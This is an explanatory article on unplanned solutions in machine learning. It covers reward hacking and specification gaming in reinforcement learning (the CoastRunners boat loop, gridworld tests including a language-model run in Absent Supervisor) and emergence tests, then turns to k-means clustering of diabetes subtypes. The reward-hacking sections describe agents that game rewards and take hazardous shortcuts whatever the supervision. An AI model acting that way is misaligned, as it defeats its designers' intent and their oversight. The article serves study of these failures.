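# Solutions that designers did not specify: emergent strategies in clustering and reinforcement learning

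## What it means for a solution to be unspecified

In machine learning, people write a procedure for finding a program instead of writing the program itself. They state what counts as a good result, supply data or a simulated world, and let a computer search for settings that score well. The program it finds is often a neural network, a large formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, which the search sets. Nobody writes down the behaviour that these numbers produce, so the system can arrive at a solution that its designers never described, and sometimes at one that they did not expect or did not want.

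People use learning partly to find solutions that they cannot fully anticipate. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that a developer who could fully specify a component's ideal behaviour could use the specification as the program. But leaving the solution open also lets the search settle on one that falls in a gap in the specification.

### What designers fix and what they leave open

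Designers of a learning system choose an objective, which is the quantity the system is built to minimise or maximise. They also choose a space of possible answers, such as all the behaviours that a network of a certain shape can produce with a certain set of controls, and a training procedure, which determines how the search moves through that space. Finally, they choose the data or, for a system that acts, the environment in which it gathers its own data. The search then finds a particular answer within these limits. In k-means clustering, a method of dividing unlabelled records into groups, researchers studying patients choose the measurements, the distance measure and the number of groups, and the algorithm determines which patients are grouped together.

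Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use "task specification" broadly, to mean the reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. This seems right, because an engineer who trains a robot in a simulator has also specified the simulator's bugs, whether or not anyone knows about them. Even with the same objective, a better algorithm can produce a worse outcome. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer one would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer intended.

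### Unwritten, unanticipated, unwanted

"The designers did not specify it" can mean that they did not write the behaviour as a rule, that they did not foresee it, or that they did not want it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) note in *BXRL* that engineers who reward a two-legged robot for forward speed usually get upright balance and a walking gait without having formalised either one. Only the first meaning applies here, because the engineers expected and wanted the gait. All three meanings apply to a simulated robot that Krakovna and colleagues describe, which was also meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

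The other combinations also occur. Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised human experts and helped it beat Lee Sedol, so the move was unanticipated but wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides examples of behaviour that people anticipate but do not want. Each of its small test worlds is a grid of cells with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the researchers actually want. In some of these worlds, the researchers deliberately made the two differ, so it is no surprise when an agent pursues the reward in ways they do not want.

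Each sense requires different evidence. Reading the code shows whether a behaviour is unwritten, but learned behaviour nearly always is, so this sense is the least informative of the three. The best evidence of whether a behaviour was unanticipated is a record of what people expected beforehand. Whether it was unwanted depends on their purpose. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over. This is a failure for someone who needs stacked blocks, but a good sign for someone testing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a novel way to reach the stated objective. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum with move 37 at the other end, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable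 ones from the rest.

### The boat that did not finish

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes RL's best-known unspecified solution, which arose in a computer game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the game as a boat race where the aim is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

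The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

The basic terms of RL all have a counterpart in this game. The learner is the agent. At each time step $t$ it receives a description of the situation, the state $s_t$, and takes an action $a_t$, such as steering left. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r_t$, and a new state. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. What the agent is trained to maximise is the expected value of the return,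 the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A common training method compares the return that followed an action with the return expected from the state in which it was taken, and makes the action more probable if its return was higher. $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ from the start of the game. Finishing a race is not part of these definitions, and it affects the agent's training only through the reward it brings.

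An invented race with simpler numbers shows how a loop can follow from the formula. Suppose that finishing pays 100 points once, at step 60, and ends the race. Circling pays 10 points every 10 steps, for ever. The discount factor is 0.99 a step. Then:

- Finishing is worth $100 \times 0.99^{60}$, or about 55.
- Looping is worth $10 \times (0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + \dots) = 10 \times \frac{0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}}$, or about 95.

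An agent that maximises return will loop, even if it learns without error and has no dislike of racing. Changing the discount factor would not help, because with these rewards looping is better at every value between 0 and 1. Heavy discounting shrinks a prize at step 60 far more than ten points at step 10, and light discounting makes the endless loop worth more and more. Ending every run at step 60 would make finishing better, because the loop would return only about 43 by then and needs nine circuits, until step 90, to pull ahead. A finishing prize of 173 or more would have the same effect. The best behaviour therefore depends on small design choices, such as the length of a run and the size of a prize, that nobody thinks of as instructions.

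The real game had choices of this kind too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes from machine learning, argue that one cannot analyse the reward function alone. If the targets had been in slightly different places, or the track had no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. This is a conjecture, since they did not retrain an agent on an altered track, but the arithmetic above makes it plausible.

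Some retellings of the story differ from OpenAI's account. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran its experiments on its own platform, Universe. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. This second difference matters a little for identifying the researchers' mistake, which was to trust an incentive already in the game rather than to add a bad one.

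### Reward hacking

When an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose the reward stood for, as the boat did, researchers call it reward hacking. "Specification gaming" means nearly the same thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as a long-recognised curiosity of classical RL that has become a systemic risk now that developers train large language models by reward.

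Dharna and colleagues divide the cases by where the flaw lies. In some, the scoring is wrong, and the agent follows the rules but misses the goal. The remedy is to change what earns reward. In others, the scoring is reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, and the remedy is to fix the bug or enforce the missing constraint. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and the boat is a borderline case because either a different scoring rule or a different track might have prevented the loop.

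A more exact definition appears in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). Let $R$ be the reward that the agent observes in training and $R^*$ the reward that the designers intended. A change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ induces reward hacking if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

In the invented race, suppose the intended reward is only the 100 points for finishing. Changing from finishing to looping raises the observed return from 55 to 95 and lowers the intended return from 55 to zero, so the change counts as hacking under the formal definition. That definition requires the intended return to fall, however. An agent that begins with random steering and never reaches the finishing line already has an intended return of zero. If it goes straight from random steering to looping, its intended return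 does not fall, and no step of its training counts as hacking, even though it ends up with the same looping behavior. The everyday definition is broader because it also covers training that never raised the intended return.

In principle, almost any two rewards can conflict in this way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair can be unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one reward is constant and so gives a learner nothing to learn from. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do always exist for deterministic policies and for any finite set of policies. The proof for the full set shows that there are policies on which the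 two rewards disagree, but not that a given search will find them.

The definition also distinguishes reward hacking from plain failure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the gridworlds without further training. In Absent Supervisor, every model took the shorter path through a hazardous region whether or not a supervisor was present, and the visible reward was consistently higher than the hidden one, which fits the definition. In Boat Race, a grid-sized relative of CoastRunners, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged about −9 on the hidden measure and −20 on the visible reward. A larger budget for generating text did not help, which is some evidence of a stable tendency to loop. But because its visible reward was negative, the model was not earning high reward by any route, and "hacking" seems the wrong word.

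### Emergence as a gap between two languages

Behaviour that nobody wrote down also goes by the name of emergence. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that researchers were handing out the label too freely, often as a substitute for finding the cause of what they saw. Their field, artificial life, studies lifelike behaviour in simulated creatures and robots. They proposed a test with three conditions:

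- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in a language, L1.
- **Observation.** An observer who is fully aware of the design describes what the running system does, over a period of time, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

Langton's ant, a program with fixed rules and no learning, passes the test. The ant moves one cell at a time on a grid, flips the colour of each cell it lands on, and turns left or right according to the colour it found there. After many thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. No rule describes a highway. A wall-following robot built by Luc Steels fails the test. Steels had called its behaviour emergent because the robot does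 not sense or use its distance from the wall as a category. Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knows that the robot both seeks walls and avoids obstacles can readily work out that it will follow walls.

Flocking is the most revealing case that Ronald and colleagues discuss. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated birds that followed three steering rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their heading, and stay near their average position. The flock parted smoothly around obstacles and rejoined, which observers at the time took as a clear case of emergence. By 1999 the technique was so common in computer graphics that, as Ronald and colleagues concede, one could deny that it still passed their test. Whether a system counts as emergent under this test therefore depends partly on the observer, and the judgment can change even when the program does not.

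The boat is a good example of a behaviour that soon stops being surprising. The design language covers points, controls and an update rule, while the language of observation covers lagoons, circles and timing. OpenAI's researchers did not expect the boat to circle, but summing the discounted rewards largely explains why it does. Ronald and colleagues judge emergence by how easily the observer can bridge the gap between the two languages, and by that standard the circling is only weakly emergent.

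Learned networks can puzzle their observers for longer. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns and to robots whose behaviour comes from simulated evolution. Both passed, because even an observer who knows every connection and weight cannot fully explain how the network handles new inputs, or predict its output without doing the computation. They used the term "unsurprising surprise" for the attitude of an engineer who expects the method to work but cannot say how the product does it. They also noted that evolutionary robotics is an awkward case for the test, because the designer usually states the objective itself in L2, the observer's language, asking for "obstacle avoidance" and not for a pattern of motor currents. Only the strategy is then missing from the design.

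Altmann and colleagues define emergence without relying on surprise. They assume an ideal specification of what the designer wants from a whole group of agents, and a written specification for each agent. They count as emergent the patterns in which the agents meet their written specifications but violate the ideal one. In one of their two test worlds, two agents must each reach a target in the other's room, with a bottleneck between the rooms. Whether the agents learn their routes or only plan them, each ignores the other, and together they run into trouble that neither has alone. Under this definition, whether a behavior counts as emergent does not depend on the observer. However, the definition requires an ideal specification, which, as Altmann and colleagues admit, people rarely have.

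In a more modest usage, an emergent strategy is a pattern of behaviour that appears through training or interaction and that people describe in terms absent from the rules. The term does not imply suddenness or intention, or that anybody foresaw or wanted the strategy.

### Measuring a behaviour and testing an explanation

To say that an agent "loops" or "cheats" is to describe it in L2, and such words need pinning down before anyone can check them. Rachum and colleagues do this with a behaviour measure, which they define as any function from policies to numbers,

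$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies and a larger value means that the policy exhibits the behaviour more strongly. They have in mind tendencies that recur across many episodes, not single actions. Suppose a music service plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10 percent of all requests. No single choice of that song needs explaining, but the habit does.

Rachum and colleagues use a simulated motorway as their demonstration. The agent loses a point for a collision and gains up to 0.4 a step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right. During the first million steps of training, it learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and by four million steps its survival rate had climbed from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up and crashed more often, but the extra reward for speed offset the penalties. To track this change through training separately from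 the reward, they picked six situations in which a particular action leads to a crash within two time steps, and averaged the policy's probabilities of taking those actions.

The quality of such a measure depends on which situations it includes. If one policy overtakes when the car in front is 20 metres away and another when it is 10 metres away, a measure built around the 20-metre case will give the second policy a misleadingly low score. Policies can also behave arbitrarily in situations they never reach in practice, so including those situations adds noise.

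The reward alone doesn't show which policy an agent has learned, because quite different policies can earn the same amount. With a finishing prize of 173 in the invented race, the boat that finishes and the boat that circles forever are both worth about 95. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that answer questions using a search tool. Two agents can have identical accuracy while one searches for evidence and the other guesses from memory. Only the one that searches generalises beyond memorised facts, so their scores diverge when the questions change.

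A behaviour measure shows what an agent does, but not why. Finding out why requires an intervention test, which changes one thing in the environment or the network and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Dharna and colleagues report a successful example, in which a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, hoping it would explore. The agent stayed in the starting town, at a spot with animated water, flowers and passers-by. Whidden thought the moving pictures kept producing screens that counted as new. Raising the threshold for what counted as new removed those rewards, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

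Closing a loophole does not always restore the intended behaviour. In a set of battles based on the game *StarCraft II*, agents rewarded for damage let enemy units regenerate their shields to damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers patched this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. The patch confirmed the source of the reward and exposed another gap in the specification. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends that any report of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed, the number of independent runs, and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

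It also matters whether the agent can learn again after the change. Suppose someone stopped the targets in the lagoon from reappearing. If a boat trained from scratch no longer circled, that would support the claim that the reappearing targets made circling rewarding, but it would reveal little about what the original network had learned. To find that out, one would freeze the original network and run it in the altered lagoon. A policy that steers towards visible targets should leave once the targets are gone, while one that has only learned to turn left at that spot should keep circling.

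## Diabetes patients: groups found by k-means clustering

Nobody knows beforehand which groups of patients are correct, so a clustering result can't be checked just by looking at it. In CoastRunners, by contrast, anyone watching can see that the boat never finishes the race. K-means always returns groups, and researchers have to find out whether those groups exist apart from the procedure that produced them.

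Doctors divide most diabetes patients between type 1, in which the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, and type 2, a broad category that covers most other cases. In 2018 researchers in Sweden and Finland clustered thousands of newly diagnosed adults and proposed five groups in place of the two types. Teams on several continents have since reported similar groups, but they disagree about what the repetition proves, largely because of how k-means works.

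### The k-means procedure

K-means treats each patient as a point in a space with one coordinate per measurement. The designer chooses the number of groups, $k$. The objective is to divide the points into groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ so that this sum is as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $C_j$, the average of its points. The objective value of a grouping is therefore the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group.

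There are about $6 \times 10^{29}$ ways to divide even 100 points into two groups, so a computer cannot try them all. The usual shortcut is Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Place $k$ centres, for example on $k$ data points picked at random.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

Reassigning points and moving centres never increase the total squared distance from points to their centres. A point switches groups only when another centre is nearer, and each centre moves to the average of its group's points, which is the position with the smallest total squared distance to them. Because the number of possible groupings is finite, the algorithm must eventually stop, but it may stop at a grouping that it cannot improve and that is not the best one.

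Four points at the corners of a rectangle, (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3), can be split into two groups ($k = 2$) in several ways. Splitting left from right puts the centres at (0,1.5) and (4,1.5). Each point is 1.5 from its centre, so the sum of squared distances is $4 \times 1.5^2 = 9$. Splitting top from bottom puts the centres at (2,0) and (2,3). Each point is then 2 from its centre, and the sum is $4 \times 2^2 = 16$. No split into two groups gives a sum below 9.

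If Lloyd's algorithm starts with its centres on the two left-hand points, (0,0) and (0,3), the point (4,0) is 4 away from the lower centre and 5 from the upper one, so it joins the lower group. Likewise, (4,3) joins the upper group. The centres move to (2,0) and (2,3). Every point is already grouped with its nearer centre, so the algorithm stops, and the squared distances from the points to their centres add up to 16. Two of the six possible pairs of starting points lead to this worse split. The standard remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest sum of squared distances. With 100 starts, the chance of missing the better split here is $(1/3)^{100}$.

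The best grouping depends on the choice of units, and extra runs do not change that. Switching to a horizontal unit twice as large halves every horizontal coordinate, so the right-hand points move from 4 to 2. The sum of squared distances for the left-right split is still 9, because it comes only from vertical distances. The sum for the top-bottom split falls to $4 \times 1^2 = 4$, so that split is now the best grouping, although the objects have not changed.

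A researcher who clusters patients by age and weight must likewise decide how many years count for as much as a kilogram. Researchers usually subtract the average from each measurement and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Under this convention, how much a year or a kilogram counts depends on how much age and weight happen to vary among the patients in the study.

K-means also returns $k$ groups when the data contain none. If many points are scattered uniformly at random along a line and $k$ is four, the best solution cuts the line into nearly equal quarters. The sum of squared distances from the points to their group's mean is then about 94 percent lower than with a single group, even though no gap separates any quarter from the next.

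### Kleinberg's theorem and a reply

A better algorithm might seem to be the way out. But Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can meet three simple demands at once. He considered functions that take the distances between two or more objects and return a grouping. The demands are:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
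- *Richness*: for every possible grouping of the objects, some set of distances leads the function to return it.
- *Consistency*: if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the grouping does not change.

Two extreme groupings are enough to produce a contradiction. By richness, the function puts every object in its own group for some set of distances $d_1$, and puts them all in a single group for another set $d_2$. If we multiply $d_2$ by a number so large that every distance in it exceeds every distance in $d_1$, scale invariance means the function still returns a single group. But we can also reach these enlarged distances by stretching $d_1$. Every pair of objects is in different groups under $d_1$, so by consistency the function must keep every object separate however much we stretch the distances, which contradicts the single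 group. Banning the two extreme groupings would not help much, because the same conflict arises whenever a function can return both a grouping and a finer version of it.

K-means lacks richness because it always returns the number of groups that the designer chose. Its sensitivity to units is a separate problem. K-means is scale-invariant, so multiplying all distances by the same number does not change the groups. Halving a single axis can change them, because it shortens some distances more than others.

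In *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), Ackerman and Ben-David argued that Kleinberg's impossibility result came largely from his choice of formalism, and that consistency is too strong a requirement for a clustering function. They imagined data in six groups. Some of the groups then move much further apart while the distances between others stay the same, as consistency allows, leaving three well-separated clumps. The six groups are as good as before, but three groups now describe the data better. A function that must return the best grouping should therefore switch to three, but consistency forbids the change.

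Ackerman and Ben-David therefore wrote rules for a measure that scores a given grouping. Consistency now requires only that such movements never make a grouping's score worse, and the three demands become compatible. One measure that satisfies them is the relative margin. It takes one point from each group as a representative, divides each remaining point's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios, using the representatives that give the lowest average. A lower score is better. In the rectangle, the left-right split scores 0.6 and the top-bottom split 0.75. Halving the horizontal coordinates changes the scores to about 0.67 and 0.55, so the better split changes again. Measuring groupings separately from the method that finds them seems right, but it leaves the choice of units to the user.

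### Five groups of patients

Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, worked with a registry in Scania, in southern Sweden, that enrolled more than 90 percent of eligible new patients, typically within weeks of diagnosis. They clustered the 8,980 adults who had complete data on six variables:

- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI)
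- HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the preceding months
- the presence or absence of GAD antibodies, a sign of an immune attack on the insulin-producing cells
- HOMA2-B, an estimate of how well those cells secrete insulin
- HOMA2-IR, an estimate of insulin resistance, meaning how weakly the body responds to insulin.

The researchers based their choice of variables on the theory that people develop diabetes when they can no longer secrete enough insulin to meet the extra demand caused by obesity and insulin resistance. They also wanted variables that clinics could obtain easily. They standardised the measurements, removed 42 extreme outliers and clustered men and women separately.

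To choose the number of groups, the researchers ran a two-step clustering program for every number from two to 15, and five groups came out best in both sexes. (The paper reports the "minimum silhouette width" at five, but higher values mean better separation, so "minimum" is probably a slip.) All the patients with GAD antibodies fell into one group. K-means can't handle yes-or-no variables such as the presence of these antibodies, so the researchers left those patients out and ran k-means on the rest, with $k$ fixed at four and 100 starts. This produced much the same groups, but because $k$ was fixed in advance, it did not independently confirm the number of groups.

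| Group | Share of patients | Typical features at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune diabetes (SAID) | 6.4% | GAD antibodies, early onset, relatively low BMI, little insulin, high blood sugar |
| Severe insulin-deficient diabetes (SIDD) | 17.5% | Similar to SAID but without the antibodies |
| Severe insulin-resistant diabetes (SIRD) | 15.3% | High BMI, strong insulin resistance |
| Mild obesity-related diabetes (MOD) | 21.6% | High BMI without strong insulin resistance |
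| Mild age-related diabetes (MARD) | 39.1% | Older patients, modest metabolic problems |

The groups differed in some of the complications that patients later developed. Over an average of about four years, SIRD patients developed moderate to severe chronic kidney disease at 3.3 times the rate of MARD patients, after adjustment for age and sex. In an older Scanian registry with 11 years of follow-up, their risk of end-stage kidney failure was almost five times as high. SIRD patients had reasonably low blood sugar, so a doctor who monitored only blood sugar would have had little warning. SIDD patients had the most retinopathy, an eye disease, and their odds of early signs were 1.6 times those of MARD patients. Rates of coronary disease and stroke did not differ significantly after adjustment for age and sex.

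The same division appeared in three more cohorts from Sweden and Finland, with 1,466, 844 and 3,485 patients. Some genetic evidence also supported it. A variant of the gene *TCF7L2*, which earlier work had linked to type 2 diabetes, was associated with SIDD, MOD and MARD but not with SIRD. No other genetic difference among the four groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote that they could not yet claim that the groups had different causes, or that this was the best way to classify the disease.

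The designers determined much of the outcome by choosing the variables, the standardisation and the distance measure. They also separated the patients by sex and used a score to set the number of groups. They did not specify where the centre of each group would lie or which patients would belong to it. The algorithm produced a list of coordinates, and the researchers then looked at the average measurements in each group and chose descriptive names such as "severe insulin-resistant diabetes".

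The kidney result depended least on the designers' choices, because kidney function was not among the clustering variables. Earlier research had already connected insulin resistance with kidney disease, so the result was not a complete surprise. The variables had a known medical meaning, which is a safeguard because a model that learns its own measure of similarity can base it on artefacts, such as text printed on an X-ray.

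### Stable groups need not be separate groups

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the groups' stability by drawing 2,000 new samples from their data, clustering each one, and comparing the new groups with the originals. They measured the overlap using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patients in both versions of a group divided by the number in either. Values above 0.75 conventionally count as stable, and every group averaged more than 0.8. This rules out groups that depend on a few unusual patients, but it does not show that there are gaps between the groups. Data spread evenly along a line would also pass the test, because k-means would cut large samples in nearly the same places every time.

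Silhouette width measures separation more directly. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In the original rectangle, every point in the left-right split has $a = 3$ and $b = 4.5$, giving 0.33. In the top-bottom split, $a$ and $b$ are both 4, so the silhouette is zero, and each point is as close to the other group as to its own.

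Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features*, applied this test to 114,231 newly diagnosed type 2 patients in the Swedish national register. On a sample of 20,000, the average silhouette never exceeded 0.15 for up to ten groups. They also drew an elbow plot, which shows how the total squared distance from patients to their group centres falls as the number of groups rises. If the data contain four separate groups, the curve should drop steeply up to four and then flatten. Their curve was smooth, and it looked very similar when they simulated patients from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations.

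This is strong evidence about the variables that Lugner and colleagues used, which differed from the original ones. The register had no measure of insulin, so they clustered on age, BMI, HbA1c, blood pressure, blood fats and kidney function. Their result does not show whether the original insulin measurements separate patients more cleanly.

Aoki, Hamrén and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes*, did have insulin data, from 4,694 participants in a heart-disease trial. Plotted in three dimensions, the patients' HbA1c, insulin resistance and age at diagnosis formed a dense cloud shaped like a tetrahedron, which has four corners. K-means with $k = 4$ put one group near each corner. This suggested that the subtypes recur because the measurements are correlated in similar ways everywhere, and these correlations determine the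 shape of the cloud and therefore how k-means divides it.

They ran something close to an intervention test of the explanation by varying the correlations between measurements in 100,000 virtual patients, drawn from a smooth distribution with no subgroups. With no correlations between the underlying measurements, k-means produced groups resembling SIRD, MOD and MARD, but not SIDD. Adding a correlation of 0.5 between HbA1c and fasting glucose made SIDD appear and MOD disappear. With two further weak correlations, one between BMI and insulin and one between age and HbA1c, all four subtypes appeared. When they raised the correlation between BMI and insulin from 0.25 to 0.5, to resemble the men in the trial more closely (the men's figure was 0.39), MOD disappeared again, as it had among the real men.

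Part of the structure came from how the variables were calculated. Both HOMA2 scores are computed from the same glucose and insulin values, and they had a correlation of about 0.5 even when Aoki and colleagues generated glucose and insulin independently. Because of this redundancy, *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) left out the HOMA indices and clustered on fasting insulin and glucose directly. But Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in their review of the methods, *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, consider HOMA2 indispensable for finding SIRD patients, one of the four groups.

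The simulation has limits. Aoki and colleagues used a loose standard to judge whether a subtype was present, relying on group medians such as the highest median BMI for MOD. Their trial participants had lived with diabetes for 8.7 years on average and also had cardiovascular disease. The result shows that the same four groups would keep appearing even if diabetes had no distinct kinds, so their reappearance is weak evidence either way. It does not prove that distinct kinds don't exist. The correlations are real and may reflect real differences in how people become ill.

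### Do the groups predict anything better?

A grouping might be useful even if its borders are arbitrary. Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, tested whether the groups help to predict outcomes, using data from ADOPT, a trial that had randomly assigned 4,351 newly diagnosed patients to one of three drugs. The clusters appeared again and differed in how quickly blood sugar control worsened. The clusters explained 8 percent of the variation in that rate, compared with 9 percent for age at diagnosis alone.

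The gap was much wider for kidney disease. Dennis and colleagues compared predictions by the C-statistic, the chance that a model correctly picks which of two patients will develop the disease sooner. Guessing scores 0.5. The clusters scored 0.58, compared with 0.90 for kidney function at the start of the trial. Once they adjusted for that starting kidney function, the clusters no longer differed.

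That comparison was somewhat uneven, because the trial defined kidney disease as filtration falling below a fixed threshold, and patients who started just above it had the least distance to fall. Only 80 of the 3,694 patients in the analysis crossed the threshold. But the groups also showed no difference in the time until filtration fell by 30 percent, a measure that doesn't depend on how close a patient started to the threshold.

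Choosing a drug is a more practical test of the clusters. Dennis and colleagues used data from the ADOPT trial to build two rules for choosing one. The first used the patient's cluster, and the second used sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c directly. They then tested both rules on a second trial, RECORD. Over three years, patients who happened to receive the drug recommended by the cluster rule had HbA1c 1.8 mmol/mol lower than patients who did not. The difference was 3.9 mmol/mol for the other rule.

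Ahlqvist, Tuomi and Groop (2019), in *Clusters provide a better holistic view of type 2 diabetes*, objected that the trials had excluded many of the most important patients. The same entry criteria would have excluded 90 percent of the SIDD patients and half of the SIRD patients in Scania. They also thought the follow-up was too short to reveal much about kidney outcomes, and argued that the groups, unlike a formula tuned to one outcome, give insight into causes. Dennis and colleagues replied to the letter, agreeing that their models reveal little about mechanisms and that both approaches have a role. They still preferred direct measurements for treatment decisions, partly because clinics rarely measure the fasting insulin or C-peptide needed to calculate HOMA2 scores.

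The objection about selected patients does not affect the main argument, though it is a good objection. A group label is computed from a patient's measurements, so it cannot contain more information than they do and usually contains less. Lugner and colleagues show this most clearly, because their clusters and their prediction model used the same nine variables in the same unselected population. For deaths, the four clusters scored 0.66 on a measure like the C-statistic, compared with 0.77 for the model.

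Mori and colleagues show how the loss affects individuals by describing two women diagnosed at 58 with identical blood results but BMIs of 30.0 and 30.5. The original Swedish cluster centres put the first in MARD and the second in MOD. In a German cohort that they cite, almost one patient in four changed subtype within five years. Researchers can report the certainty of each assignment on a scale from 0 to 1, but the median in a German cohort of 859 was only 0.13.

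### Replications and clinical use

By 2023 the systematic review *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* had counted 22 studies that identified the four non-autoimmune subtypes. The strength of this evidence depends on whether each study could have found different groups. Some studies assign new patients to the original Swedish cluster centres, which guarantees that the four groups will appear. Others compute new centres but fix the number of clusters, $k$, at four. Mori and colleagues report that only 18 of the 43 replication studies in an earlier literature review let the number of groups vary, and seven of those 18 recovered the original four. Some of the 18 lacked the HOMA2 scores, so not every failure was a fair test.

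*Diverse combination of factors associated with the development of diabetic kidney disease* (2025), one of the largest recent replications, let the number of groups vary. It used a Japanese registry of 12,093 people. After the researchers set aside the autoimmune patients, the elbow method suggested four groups in both men and women, and the share of patients in each group was broadly similar to the Swedish results. Reading an elbow plot involves judgement, and Aoki and colleagues found no support for four groups in their own data, but this replication is better evidence for four groups than a study that assumed that number.

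The proportions vary widely in other cohorts. Among 541 Ghanaians with diabetes, *Subgroups of adult-onset diabetes* found 73 percent in the obesity-related group. In the German cohort of 859, *Recognising, quantifying and accounting for classification uncertainty in type 2 diabetes subtypes* (2025) placed only 18 people in SIDD. Groups with the same label can also have different profiles. *Exploring Genetic Heterogeneity in Type 2 Diabetes Subtypes* (2025) matched 254 patients to the four usual labels, but its MOD patients developed diabetes later than its SIRD patients, the reverse of the usual description, and its SIRD group had the highest BMI.

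Supporters of the subtypes want prospective trials that match treatments to subtypes, and *Diabetes mellitus as a multisystem disease* (2025) also stresses the need for them. Mori and colleagues know of only one trial designed to test whether the subtypes respond differently to treatment. It gave 126 SIDD patients and 113 SIRD patients drugs from two newer classes, GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors. The GLP-1 drugs lowered blood sugar more in both groups, by similar margins. A patient's starting HbA1c made a significant difference to which drug worked better, but the subtype did not. However, the trial lasted six months, its entry rules left the two groups with fairly similar blood sugar, and it did not measure protection of the heart and kidneys, where supporters expect the larger benefit.

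Dennis and others have developed a model that predicts a patient's response to five classes of drug from nine routine measurements, without assigning the patient to a group. In a validation set of British primary-care records, HbA1c fell about 5 mmol/mol more in patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation than in those whose treatment did not. In trial populations the difference was about 2 mmol/mol. Mori and colleagues, who include Dennis, favour such models for choosing treatment and see the subtypes as a way to study mechanisms. Neither approach has much of a track record in routine care. A 2023 consensus report that Mori and colleagues quote called the clinical translation of precision medicine in diabetes "largely aspirational".

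## Chest X-rays: an unsupervised model that matched images by their text labels

The researchers who clustered diabetes patients chose which measurements to compare, but when a neural network learns from images, training determines which features make two images count as similar. Two X-rays of patients with the same disease can therefore match for a reason unrelated to the disease.

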